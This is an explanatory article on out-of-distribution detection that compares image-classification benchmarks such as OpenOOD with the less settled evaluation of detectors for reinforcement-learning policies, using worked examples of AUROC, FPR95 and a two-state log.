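# Out-of-distribution detection in sequential decision-making: why its benchmarks lag behind image classification and what a fair one requires

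## What is out-of-distribution detection, and what changes when a system acts over time?

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising when a machine-learning system has received data unlike its training data. Data are in-distribution (ID) when they come from the process that produced the training data. They are out-of-distribution (OOD) when they come from a different process or, under a second definition, from a region that the training data do not cover. If a delivery drone meets a very rare obstacle in the city where its makers gathered their data, the obstacle is ID under the first definition but may be OOD under the second. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) points out that the field has no agreed definition and often leaves the one it uses implicit. Anyone testing a detector therefore has to state which definition they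 are using.

An image classifier trained on cats, dogs and horses has no class for otters, so when it receives a photograph of one, it returns one of its three labels, perhaps with high confidence. The damage is one wrong label on a single strange input. If a motor begins to stick in a robot arm that moves parcels, the arm's learned controller keeps issuing commands that suit a working motor. Every camera image and joint reading may look ordinary at first. The anomaly is in how little the arm moves after each command, and each shortfall changes the next input to the controller.

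A classifier's confidence alone is a poor guide to whether an input is out-of-distribution. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and on average it gave its chosen digit a probability of 91%. But when they compared a randomly chosen real digit with a randomly chosen noise image, the classifier was more confident about the real digit about 90% of the time. Low confidence relative to what is normal for the classifier so became the standard baseline for detection.

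### Scores, thresholds and two common measures

A detector gives each input a score, and a higher score means that the input looks less like the training data. A threshold turns scores into alarms. Suppose a detector on the robot arm has scored ten moments of operation, and an engineer later establishes the condition of the motor at each. Five moments with a healthy motor scored 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8. Five with the sticking motor scored 4, 6, 7, 9 and 10. No threshold separates the groups cleanly:

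| Alarm at or above | Sticking-motor moments caught | Healthy moments flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| 6 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 9 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Accuracy is a poor measure of a detector's performance because faults are rare in practice. If one reading in a thousand is faulty, a detector that never raises an alarm is right 99.9% of the time.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not require choosing a threshold. It equals the chance that a random OOD item scores higher than a random ID item. The five OOD scores and five healthy scores form 5 × 5 = 25 pairs. The OOD score of 4 is higher than three of the healthy scores, 6 and 7 are each higher than four, and 9 and 10 are each higher than all five. The OOD score is therefore higher in 3 + 4 + 4 + 5 + 5 = 21 pairs, so the AUROC is 21/25, or 0.84. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking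 gives 1.0.

FPR95 measures performance at one strict threshold instead. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) defines it as the share of ID items that raise a false alarm when the threshold catches 95% of OOD items. With only five OOD items, catching at least 95% means catching all of them, so the threshold has to drop to 4. The healthy moments that scored 5 and 8 then set off the alarm, and FPR95 is 40%. Lower is better, and a detector with no information scores near 95%, not 50%. If the arm takes ten readings a second, a 40% false-alarm rate means four alarms a second when nothing is wrong, even with a respectable AUROC of 0.84.

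Much image research uses the same name for a different number. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, treat ID images as the positive class and report the share of OOD images that pass as normal when the threshold accepts 95% of ID images. The survey *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) defines the number the same way. On the ten scores, accepting all five healthy moments puts the threshold just above 8, so the OOD scores 4, 6 and 7 pass as normal and the result is 60% instead of 40%. Swapping the classes leaves the AUROC unchanged if the scores also change sign.

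### States, actions and learning from a log

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with systems like the arm. The arm's *state* is its situation at one moment, described by its joint angles, speeds and the position of the parcel. An *action* is a command to the motors, and the *policy* is the rule the controller uses to choose an action in each state. The *dynamics* are the probabilities of the next state given the current state and action, and the sticking motor changes these probabilities. After each action, the controller receives a *reward*, a number that might be positive for a parcel in the right place and slightly negative for every second that passes. One step of experience (state, action, reward, next state) is a *transition*, and the transitions in one attempt at the task, or *episode*, form a *trajectory*. The *return* is the sum of the rewards along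 a trajectory, often with a discount γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. The goal of learning is to find a policy with a high expected return.

Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write the probability of a trajectory as a product. With d₀ for the starting state, π for the policy and T for the dynamics, it begins

d₀(s₀) × π(a₀|s₀) × T(s₁|s₀,a₀) × π(a₁|s₁) × T(s₂|s₁,a₁) × …

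At each step, a policy's action helps determine the next state, so the policy influences its own future inputs, unlike an image classifier, whose answer to one photograph doesn't affect which photograph comes next.

This also affects how researchers simulate faults. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a test framework for such detectors, includes a stuck actuator much like the arm's motor. From a chosen time step, the simulated machine repeats one held action with a set probability, while the policy keeps issuing commands. The framework applies the fault during a live run. Editing the actions in a finished recording would leave the old states in place, including states the faulty machine would never have reached.

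In most reinforcement learning, the policy acts, collects new transitions and improves by learning from them. This is often too dangerous or too expensive. Levine and colleagues give the example of medical treatment, where a half-trained policy can't be tried on patients but records of past treatment exist. *Offline reinforcement learning* learns a policy from such a fixed dataset of transitions, without acting in the environment. The policy that produced the dataset is called the *behaviour policy*, and the rule it followed need not be known. In the medical example, it is whatever the physicians did. It may also be a mixture of several policies, as it might be for the parcel arm if the data came from years of human operators and older controllers.

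To do better than the behavior in its log, an offline learner must act differently, which takes it to states and actions on which it has little data. Levine and colleagues illustrate the danger with a result from imitation learning. Suppose a policy is trained on the best action for every state in a log, and errs with probability ε on states of that kind. Over an episode of H steps, the best general bound on its expected mistakes grows as H²ε, because one mistake can lead to unfamiliar states where it makes more. If the policy is instead trained on states it visits itself, the bound grows only as Hε. For an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, the two bounds are 100 mistakes and one, ignoring a constant. These are worst cases, and in some tasks the policy may recover from its mistakes, but a low error rate on logged data is not enough to show how well a policy will do once it acts.

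### Two jobs under one name

"OOD detection" in reinforcement learning covers two jobs, one after training and one during it.

In **deployment monitoring**, a monitor runs alongside a trained policy and raises an alarm. Its designers have the training data, or at least recordings of the policy working well, but usually no examples of the faults it will encounter. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, calibrates a monitor on a small set of successful runs. At each step, the monitor receives the states and actions so far, and it should raise any alarm as early as possible. Agia counts a true positive when the monitor raises an alarm at any step of a failed run, and a true negative when it raises none during a successful run. The detection time is the step of the first alarm. When a tester injects a fault at a known step, called the onset, the usual measure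 is detection delay, which is the number of steps from the onset to the first alarm. Agia's monitor is meant to detect task failure, which unfamiliar data does not always cause.

When a detector misses an unfamiliar situation, the policy keeps acting in conditions it wasn't trained for. In *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021) describe an industrial robot that shares its workspace with people and could make a fatal movement in an unfamiliar setting. Some misses are more serious than others. For Sinha and colleagues' delivery drone, failing to detect an unfamiliar bird far away matters much less than failing to detect a nearby tree.

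A false alarm interrupts useful work and triggers a fallback. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, mention a self-driving car that parks at the side of the road. A fallback can be more dangerous than continuing, as when a false alarm makes a drone land on a busy road. A classifier can often set a doubtful picture aside for a person to check later, but a robot must still choose an action while it waits, even if that action is standing still.

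**Detection during offline training** happens before the policy controls anything. Many offline methods learn a *value* for each action in each state, which is the return expected after taking that action, and then steer the policy towards high-value actions. For actions that never appear in the log, the value is an extrapolation. It can be too high or too low, and choosing the highest-value action favours overestimates. A learner with access to the environment could try such an action and correct its estimate. An offline learner has only the log, so the error can persist and spread to the values of earlier states. The detector's task is to flag actions whose values are unreliable.

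*Beyond Penalization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), for example, trains a generative model on the logged actions, adds noise to each action that the developing policy proposes, and measures how badly the model reconstructs it. A large error marks the action as OOD. Without labelled OOD actions, the paper sets the threshold at a chosen percentile of the errors on the training data. At the 95th percentile, for instance, one in twenty logged actions would count as OOD by construction.

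A miss here lets an inflated value through, and the finished policy may perform very badly. A false alarm makes training too conservative, because the learner penalises an action that the log supports. Penalising a correctly detected OOD action can also hurt the policy, because an action absent from the log can still be better than anything in it. Wang and colleagues therefore sort OOD actions into beneficial and detrimental ones and penalise only the latter. Timing hardly matters in this job. Ground truth is the harder problem, because the dataset doesn't record what would have followed from actions that nobody took.

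### From classifiers to reinforcement learning

In *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues made an early case for extending detection from classifiers to reinforcement learning. They argued that training data will always be limited, especially in sequential tasks. A system should therefore at least report when it meets a situation its training data didn't cover, so that a human supervisor can take over before a wrong prediction goes unnoticed and does harm.

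The classifier baseline did not transfer directly because it relies on class probabilities, while the networks in value-based reinforcement learning output estimates of return. Sedlmeier and colleagues instead used *epistemic uncertainty*, the part of a model's uncertainty that comes from lack of data. One of their detectors gives the value network ten output heads, each trained on a random subset of about a fifth of the data. The heads should agree where data are plentiful, so the spread among their estimates serves as the score. An alternative, dropout, repeats the estimate with random parts of the network disabled and measures the spread of the results.

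They tried multi-head networks and dropout in a small grid world. During training, the agent started in the left half and had to reach a target in the right half. For the OOD test, they swapped the two sides. With the multi-head networks, average uncertainty stayed higher in the mirrored world throughout 10,000 training episodes. With dropout, it was sometimes higher in the original world, so no threshold would have reliably separated the two.

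This result is encouraging for the multi-head detector, but it is modest evidence because it concerns averages over 30 runs in one simple world. Averages can be far apart even when individual scores overlap. The ten invented scores for the robot arm form two groups that average 3.8 and 7.2, yet the FPR95 is still 40%.

In a 2020 follow-up, *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues added a rule that flags anything whose uncertainty is more than one standard deviation above the mean on the training data. If the training data's uncertainties followed a bell curve, the rule would flag about 16% of that data. Nasvytis and colleagues credit the group with the first practical detection method in reinforcement learning that they know of. The group had noted in 2019 that image researchers could use ready-made OOD collections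 such as notMNIST, a set of letters in assorted typefaces, but that reinforcement learning had no equivalent. The group had to build its own test environments for both papers.

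## What made image-classification benchmarks comparable, and where do they still mislead?

Even with ready-made OOD collections, image-classification results were hard to compare for years because each group chose its own datasets. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) charted the test settings of more than 100 papers from leading conferences and found no consistent pattern in their datasets. The choice of datasets matters a good deal. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) compared three well-known detectors on the same 16 pairs of ID and OOD datasets and found that none was inherently better than the others.

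*OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) put 35 methods into one codebase and ran them on nine benchmarks. Four test OOD detection, and the rest come from the neighbouring fields of anomaly detection and open-set recognition. A year later, version 1.5 made the evaluation rules stricter, expanded the tests on ImageNet-1K (a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes) and added a public leaderboard.

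### A list of classes settles what counts as OOD

Both versions rest on the rule that an image is OOD if it belongs to none of the classifier's known classes. CIFAR-10, for example, contains small photographs in ten classes, including airplanes, birds and trucks. For a classifier trained on it, a picture of an apple is OOD and a picture of a truck is not. Applying this rule doesn't require estimating a probability distribution or knowing where a photograph came from. A person who knows the ten class names can settle most cases by looking at the image, and when a second dataset is also labeled, comparing the two lists of names sorts thousands of images at once. Reinforcement learning has no such list of known states and actions.

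Under this rule, data from a different process can still count as ID, such as a blurred photograph of a truck taken with a worse camera. Researchers call a change in what the image shows a *semantic shift*, and a change in how it looks while the class stays the same a *covariate shift*. In the first version of OpenOOD, near-OOD sets differ from the training data only in what they show, while far-OOD sets also plainly differ in appearance.

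### One detector, step by step

The simplest detector in OpenOOD is maximum softmax probability (MSP), the confidence baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel. Its OOD score is 1 minus the probability the classifier assigns to its top class, so a probability of 0.97 gives a score of 0.03. If the classifier labels an apple "bird" with a probability of 0.55, the score is 0.45.

To test MSP with CIFAR-10 as the ID data, version 1.5 uses a fixed recipe to train the classifier, a standard image network called ResNet-18, for 100 epochs on the 50,000 official training images. It trains three classifiers from scratch this way, because chance in training can shift the results, and every detector that works on a finished classifier gets the same three. It sets aside 1,000 of the 10,000 official test images for validation and uses the other 9,000 for the test.

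The near-OOD sets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which also show distinct objects, such as bottles and apples. CIFAR-100 comes from the same parent collection as CIFAR-10, so differences in style help a detector little. Zhang and colleagues dropped 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images that overlap with CIFAR. They also set aside 1,000 images from 20 Tiny ImageNet categories for tuning and excluded those categories from the test. The far-OOD sets contain handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes, with 1,305 overlapping scenes removed.

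MSP has no settings to tune. For detectors that do, the software tries several values and keeps the one with the best AUROC on the validation images. It then computes an AUROC for each OOD set against the 9,000 ID images and averages the results within each group. MSP's average AUROC is 0.880 for near-OOD and 0.907 for far-OOD. KNN, a detector that measures the distance to the nearest training images in the network's internal features, gets 0.906 and 0.930.

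*RankOOD* (2025) reports the same near-OOD AUROC for MSP, with an FPR95 of 48%. Under version 1.5's definition, this means that 48% of in-distribution (ID) images are falsely flagged. FPR95 also varies much more across training runs, with a standard deviation of 3.9 percentage points against a quarter of a point for AUROC. The first OpenOOD trained each model only once, so it could not measure this variation. It also treated ID images as the positive class, so its FPR95 figures are not comparable with version 1.5's.

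The separate validation data correct a common fault, which is tuning a detector on the same OOD images used to test it. Zhang and colleagues list several papers that did this, including the 2017 paper by Liang, Li and Srikant that introduced the detector ODIN. On CIFAR-10 in version 1.5, ODIN has a near-OOD AUROC of 0.829, well below that of the simpler MSP. The separate validation data may not be the only reason for the low score, because version 1.5 also leaves out two OOD sets from the ODIN paper whose obvious resizing artefacts made them easy to detect.

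Training data need the same care. Outlier exposure, a method by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, shows the classifier unrelated images during training. The first OpenOOD took these images from the whole Tiny ImageNet training set, which includes some CIFAR classes. The method scored only 0.764 on CIFAR-10's near-OOD sets, and Yang and colleagues concluded that extra data seemed unnecessary. Version 1.5 instead used 597 ImageNet categories that overlap with neither CIFAR nor the test categories, and the score rose to 0.948, the highest of any method on that test. Cleaner data may not explain the entire increase, since the method's CIFAR-100 classifier also improved, from 51% accuracy in the first version to 77% in version 1.5. Even with the cleaner data, the method helps mainly when the test images resemble the training outliers.

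### Corrupted images of known classes

A detector can do well on these tests by flagging anything that looks unusual, including a blurred photo of a dog that the classifier should recognise. *Full-spectrum* evaluation penalises this. It keeps the same OOD sets but adds images of known classes with a changed appearance to the ID test set, and the detector should accept them all. For ImageNet-1K, Zhang and colleagues added 10,000 corrupted images covering 15 corruption types at five severities, a collection of images in other visual styles, and a newly drawn sample of the same classes.

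Most detectors lost more than 0.10 of near-OOD AUROC:

| Detector | Standard | Full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.760 | 0.608 |
| SHE (distance to a stored template of each class) | 0.738 | 0.612 |
| GradNorm (size of the network's gradients) | 0.730 | 0.627 |
| MOS (training with classes arranged in groups) | 0.729 | 0.662 |

These four rank in exactly the reverse order in the second column, so a developer choosing a detector for a camera that works in rain and poor light would draw the opposite conclusion from that column.

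It isn't obvious, however, that a detector should accept all of these images. The standard ImageNet classifier labels 76% of the original test images correctly, but only 54% of the enlarged ID set. A detector that followed the full-spectrum rule perfectly would therefore accept the 46% of images that the classifier gets wrong.

### Known objects in supposedly unknown images

Comparing lists of class names proved a poor way to check whether OOD images contain known classes, compared with inspecting the images themselves. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, drew 400 random images from each of the popular OOD sets for ImageNet-1K and searched them by eye for objects from the 1,000 known classes. They left unclear cases out of the count.

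| OOD test set | Images that contain a known class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of the overlap is in the category names. Places has a category "hayfield", and "hay" is an ImageNet class. In other cases, an image happens to contain a known object, such as a zebra in the texture category "striped".

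These images penalise good classifiers. One photograph of a flying fox, a bat that is truly OOD, has oranges in the background. A strong classifier recognised the oranges with high confidence, so MSP let the image pass, which counted as an error. A weaker classifier wrongly guessed "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, so MSP flagged the image, which counted as a success. Contamination also hid part of the difference between detectors. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from Species, the share of OOD images that escaped detection fell by 26 percentage points for MSP and by 33 for a detector based on Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training classes.

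They built a replacement, NINCO, and checked every image themselves. It has 5,879 images in 64 classes, and version 1.5 uses it as one of its two near-OOD sets for ImageNet-1K. The other is SSB-hard, which still supplies half of the near-OOD average. An ideal detector would rank the truly OOD 58.4% of SSB-hard above every ID image and treat the other 41.6% like ID images, so each of those would outscore a random ID image about half the time. Its AUROC would be 0.584 + 0.416 × 0.5, or about 0.79. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.927 on SSB-hard for the best of 21 detectors with a strong classifier, EVA02-L. If the contamination estimate is roughly right, a detector can score that high only by also flagging many images that contain known objects.

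The ID data also contains errors. An earlier project relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and left 2,597 without a class. Rozumnyi and colleagues examined those using reverse image search and a language model's descriptions, and found that 655 show something identifiable outside the 1,000 classes. One labelled "electric ray", for example, shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish. Another 962 images do belong to one of the 1,000 classes, and the annotators could not settle the remaining 980.

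The 655 images make up only 1.3% of the validation set, but they form a very hard OOD test. With a threshold that passed 95% of ID images, EVA02-L and its best detector missed 65% of them, compared with 17% on NINCO. Someone had already mistaken every one of these images for a known class, so the 65% doesn't estimate how often a classifier in ordinary use would be fooled. A model that can compare an image with any written label missed only 6% when it was given the correct names of the unknown objects as alternatives. With names that a language model had guessed in advance, the lowest miss rate was about 51%. The model could tell the objects apart, but it had to be given the right names for the unknown classes.

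The data used to fit a detector can also be contaminated. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a benchmark that labeled one of the trained classes as OOD but left that class's images in the fitting data. The detector had learned to treat those images as normal, which inverted the score.

### The best detector depends on the test

Even with a common protocol, no method performs best on every benchmark. The table gives AUROCs for MSP, KNN, ReAct and Gram. ReAct clips unusually large activations inside the network before scoring, and Gram checks whether activations occur together in the patterns seen in training. The last column comes from ICONIC-444, a dataset of objects photographed in an industrial sorting machine.

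| Detector | CIFAR-10 near, v1.5 | ImageNet near, v1 | ImageNet near, v1.5 | ImageNet far, v1.5 | ICONIC-444 near |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.880 | 0.693 | 0.760 | 0.852 | 0.799 |
| KNN | 0.906 | 0.808 | 0.711 | 0.902 | 0.843 |
| ReAct | 0.871 | 0.793 | 0.774 | 0.937 | 0.810 |
| Gram | 0.587 | 0.683 | 0.617 | 0.797 | 0.881 |

On ImageNet, KNN was the best of the detectors that work with already-trained classifiers on the first version's near-OOD images. In version 1.5, it is worse than MSP on near-OOD images and better on far-OOD images. But the two versions define "near" differently. Version 1.5 moved iNaturalist and OpenImage-O from the near group to the far group and replaced them with SSB-hard and NINCO.

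Zhang and colleagues sorted the CIFAR sets into near- and far-OOD by what the images show. They found this too ambiguous for ImageNet's 1,000 varied classes, so they grouped the ImageNet sets by how hard they were for detectors. Near-OOD images are therefore harder on ImageNet partly by definition. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) instead measures distances between datasets, using the features of CLIP, a model trained on images and text. By this measure, the house numbers that OpenOOD calls far-OOD for CIFAR-10 are only at a middle distance from it, although they are far from Tiny ImageNet.

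Holding the classifier fixed is fair to the detectors, but their ranking may not carry over to other classifiers. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but with different recipes. Average detection performance improved with classification accuracy up to about 76%, the standard recipe's level, and then declined slightly. Many detectors had in effect been fitted to the standard recipe. ReAct performed much worse with the recipes that produce the most accurate classifiers, while Gram's performance barely changed.

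*ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026), the sorting-machine dataset by the same three researchers, gives the clearest case of a reversal in detector rankings. They photographed more than three million objects, mostly foods such as grains and nuts, as they fell past a camera. They handled one class at a time and cleaned the machine between runs, which leaves little room for contamination. Of 22 detectors, Gram ranked first on both near-OOD and far-OOD images, although it had been among the weakest in version 1.5. Krumpl and colleagues suggest that uniform pictures of single objects suit detectors that use internal features, and that some methods that excel on ImageNet were developed and validated on it. Both explanations are plausible, but the comparison can't separate a real difference between domains from overfitting to a popular test.

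Although Gram leads, it is not ready for factory use. At a threshold that passes 95% of good items, it misses 36% of near-OOD objects. Rejecting 5% of good items is usually too wasteful in practice, but a threshold that passes 99% of them raises the share of missed near-OOD objects to 55%.

An average score can also hide a gross failure. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore added 17 "unit tests", simple synthetic inputs that any good detector should catch, and suggested counting a test as failed if the detector misses more than 10% of its images. Mahalanobis distance with one pretrained network, ConvNext, did well on NINCO, yet it accepted every all-black, all-white and all-grey image as in-distribution, and a covered or broken camera could produce such images.

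No detector is best in every setting, but suitable ones can be partly predicted. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier predicted a shortlist of detectors solely from how tightly a classifier's internal features cluster by class. On a type of network not used to fit the predictor, the average gap between the shortlist's best detector and the best one available was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap for the strongest single detector used throughout.

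### The design features that did the work

- **Ground truth:** a person can check whether an image shows a known class, which is also how Bitterwolf and colleagues could find and measure the contamination.
- **Test data:** every detector faces the same ID and OOD images, so a developer cannot leave out the sets on which a method does badly.
- **Near and far groups:** separate scores expose detectors, such as KNN on ImageNet, that beat the baseline on one group and lose to it on the other.
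- **Harmless variation:** full-spectrum tests show which detectors merely react to an unusual appearance.
- **Classifiers:** shared models or training recipes keep a better network from passing for a better detector, and repeated runs show how much of a difference is chance.
- **Tuning and outlier data:** their categories do not appear in the OOD test sets.
- **Metrics:** AUROC and FPR95 are computed in the same way for every method, with the positive class stated.
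- **Code and leaderboard:** old and new detectors run with the same image preprocessing, and anyone can repeat the comparison.

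## What does distribution shift mean for states and actions?

Reinforcement learning has no list of known classes that determines what counts as OOD. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2023), Haider et al. complained that researchers did not agree on what OOD means in reinforcement learning. This is partly because the term covers changes in different parts of the process that generates a trajectory. The formula for a trajectory's probability has a separate factor for each part, so it can be used to distinguish these changes.

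### Which factor changes

The simplest version of that formula assumes that the policy sees the state directly. A real controller sees only an *observation*, such as a camera image or a joint reading, which may be noisy or incomplete. Levine and colleagues link the two with an observation model E, which gives the probability of each observation in a given state. If o₀ is the first observation, the probability of a whole trajectory begins

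d₀(s₀) × E(o₀|s₀) × π(a₀|o₀) × T(s₁|s₀,a₀) × E(o₁|s₁) × π(a₁|o₁) × …

For the robot arm that moves parcels, each factor can change on its own:

| Factor | What it governs | Example of a change |
|---|---|---|
| d₀ | Start states | Parcels arrive on the other side of the belt |
| E | Observations | The camera slips and points lower |
| π | Actions | A newly trained controller takes over |
| T | Dynamics | A motor begins to stick |

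In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) use a similar factorisation and add a factor for the reward. They also consider whether the change happens between training and deployment, during operation, or both.

How much a policy's performance drops under distribution shift depends on which factor changes, so calling a method "robust to distribution shift" is not very informative. Wibowo and colleagues reanalysed published results for policies that control a simulated robot hand from camera images. PIE-G lost about 30% of its training success rate under a strong change of colours and 81% under a large change of camera view. SGQN lost about 64% and 43% under the same changes. The percentages are approximate because the team read the training success rates off published graphs, but the reversal in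 the methods' ranking is large.

Some shifts leave each step looking normal on its own. Suppose a sensor's errors have a standard deviation of one unit and are independent from step to step. A fault then makes each error equal to 95% of the previous one plus a small new random error, just large enough to keep the standard deviation at one. Each reading taken alone has the same distribution as before, but the change from one error to the next now has a standard deviation of 0.32 units instead of 1.41. The formula can't represent this shift because it makes each observation depend only on the current state. Nasvytis and colleagues argue that real faults, such as a smudge on a lens, often produce such persistent errors, and their detector, DEXTER, looks for patterns across several steps. The formula can represent the shift if the state includes the current error, but the fault then becomes a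 change in dynamics.

### How a policy changes the states it visits

The *discounted state-action occupancy* measures how much of its time a policy spends in each state taking each action, with later steps counting for less:

dπ(s,a) = (1−γ) × [P₀(s,a) + γP₁(s,a) + γ²P₂(s,a) + …]

Here Pₜ(s,a) is the chance that policy π is in state s and takes action a at step t. The factor 1−γ makes all the shares add up to 1. Adding up the shares of every action in a state gives the state occupancy dπ(s), which also obeys a recursion that Levine and colleagues use:

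dπ(s′) = (1−γ) d₀(s′) + γ × Σ dπ(s) π(a|s) T(s′|s,a)

The sum runs over all states s and actions a. The first term counts starts in s′, and the second counts arrivals from the previous step. Because π appears in the second term, a new policy generally changes the states visited even when the start states and dynamics stay the same.

Small differences between policies compound over a trajectory. If the environment is unchanged and a trajectory is possible under both an old and a new policy, the factors for its start state, observations and dynamics are the same under both. The ratio of the trajectory's two probabilities is then the product of the ratios of the policies' action probabilities at each step. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each of 20 actions, it is about a million times as likely to produce the trajectory. A policy can therefore look close to the training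 data at each step even when its whole trajectories are very far from it.

### A log with two states and two actions

A machine has two states, Left and Right, and two actions, L and R. Its log holds 1,000 transitions, each from a separate one-step recording:

| State | Action L | Action R |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 810 | 90 |
| Right | 0 | 100 |

Suppose a new policy chooses L in Right. The log contains 100 transitions from Right and 810 with L, so neither is unusual by itself. If states and actions were unrelated, about 81 transitions would contain both, but none do. A detector that checks states and actions separately will miss this pair. To catch it, a detector must evaluate the action given the state, as Wang and colleagues do when they score proposed actions in offline training.

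Such pairs can cause errors during training, before the policy runs. When a logged transition ends in Right, a typical value-based learner estimates the value of the policy's next action there. If the policy would choose L, no data support that estimate. In the methods Levine and colleagues discuss, unfamiliar states become a problem only when the policy acts, because training evaluates actions only in logged states.

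Suppose that L keeps the machine in Left, R moves it from Left to Right, and R in Right keeps it there. Every episode starts in Left, and γ is 0.99. A policy that always picks R is in Left only for the first step, so its occupancy is 0.01 for Left and 0.99 for Right. In the log, only 10% of transitions start in Right. Yet the policy uses only two pairs, R in Left and R in Right, and the log contains 90 examples of one and 100 of the other. Every individual step the policy takes therefore has examples in the log, and only the frequencies over many steps differ.

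Then the machine develops a fault, and R in Left no longer has any effect. The state, the action, the pair and even the next state are all familiar, but the log has no case in which R in Left led to Left:

| Event | State | Action | Pair | Pair with next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L in Right | Logged | Logged | Never logged | Never logged |
| R in Left, then Right | Logged | Logged | Logged | Logged |
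| R in Left, then Left | Logged | Logged | Logged | Never logged |

A detector that compares state frequencies with the log would rate the broken machine as more normal than the healthy one. With R broken, the always-R policy spends all its time in Left, which is much closer to the log's 90% than the 1% it spends there on a healthy machine.

A detector that predicts the next state from the current state alone would also miss the fault, because 810 of the 900 logged transitions from Left ended in Left. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this masking and tests giving the prediction model the commanded action as well. This raised the measure of how well the detector separates normal from shifted data by only 0.010, though alarms came six steps sooner. The paper attributes the small gain to its policies,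 which nearly always chose the same action in a given state, so the model could already infer the action from the state. The two-state log is different because it contains both L and R actions in Left. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) also bases detection on estimated transitions.

Checking the next state works only if the detector can observe it. Wibowo and colleagues imagine an agent that starts on the left with probability 0.7 and has a camera that shows the true side. Later the probability falls to 0.3 and the camera mirrors the scene. The camera shows "left" 70% of the time in both cases, although both d₀ and E have changed. No detector could find this shift from the first observations alone, however many it collected. Once the agent moves, its mirrored movements can reveal the fault.

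Whether the always-R policy's data on the healthy machine are OOD depends on the definition, because they come from a different process, since π has changed, but the log covers every transition in them. Authors also disagree on whether to call this a distribution shift. Levine and colleagues do, because the learned functions are applied to a different mix of data from the one they were trained on. Wibowo and colleagues reserve the term for a change in the mechanisms that generate the data, and treat policy updates as ordinary learning. Their convention suits a tester who injects a fault and knows which mechanism it alters. For offline training, it would exclude the central problem, since a learner can encounter unfamiliar actions even in a stable environment.

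Both problems can occur together. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) deals with off-dynamics reinforcement learning, in which a policy trained on data logged under one set of dynamics has to work under another.

### Support and density

The *support* of a distribution is the set of things it can produce, however rarely. L in Right seems to lie outside the support of the two-state log, but 100 recordings can't prove it. If the behaviour policy chose L there 1% of the time, there would be a 37% chance of seeing no example in 100 tries. If it chose L 3% of the time, the chance would be about 5%.

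Continuous actions make the problem much worse. A log may contain a motor command of 0.3717 volts and none of 0.3718. If only exact matches count, almost every new command falls outside the data. But if the behaviour policy adds Gaussian noise to its commands, every voltage is possible, so no command falls outside the support. A usable test has to lie between these extremes, so someone must choose how far a command can be from the logged ones, or how improbable it can be under the behaviour policy, before it counts as out of distribution.

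For discrete actions, Levine and colleagues describe a measure that treats an action as unsupported if the behaviour policy takes it with probability ε or less, where ε is a chosen cut-off. The measure adds up the probability that the new policy gives to these actions. In Left, the behaviour policy chose R 10% of the time, so the always-R policy puts none of its probability there on unsupported actions if ε is 5%, but all of it if ε is 15%. Wang and colleagues faced a similar choice with their percentile threshold. A stricter threshold worked better on data from a narrow range of behaviour, and a looser one worked better on more varied data.

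There is still good reason to care about support rather than frequency, because the best action in a log may be a rare one. Levine and colleagues reproduce an example of a corridor in which the behaviour policy strongly prefers to step left, while the goal lies to the right. A learner that has to stay close to the logged frequencies will also mostly step left and will seldom reach the goal. A learner that only has to stay within the support can step right every time, because the behaviour policy sometimes steps right in every cell. However, the log contains few examples of a rare action, and the action's value estimate may be inaccurate even though it is within the support.

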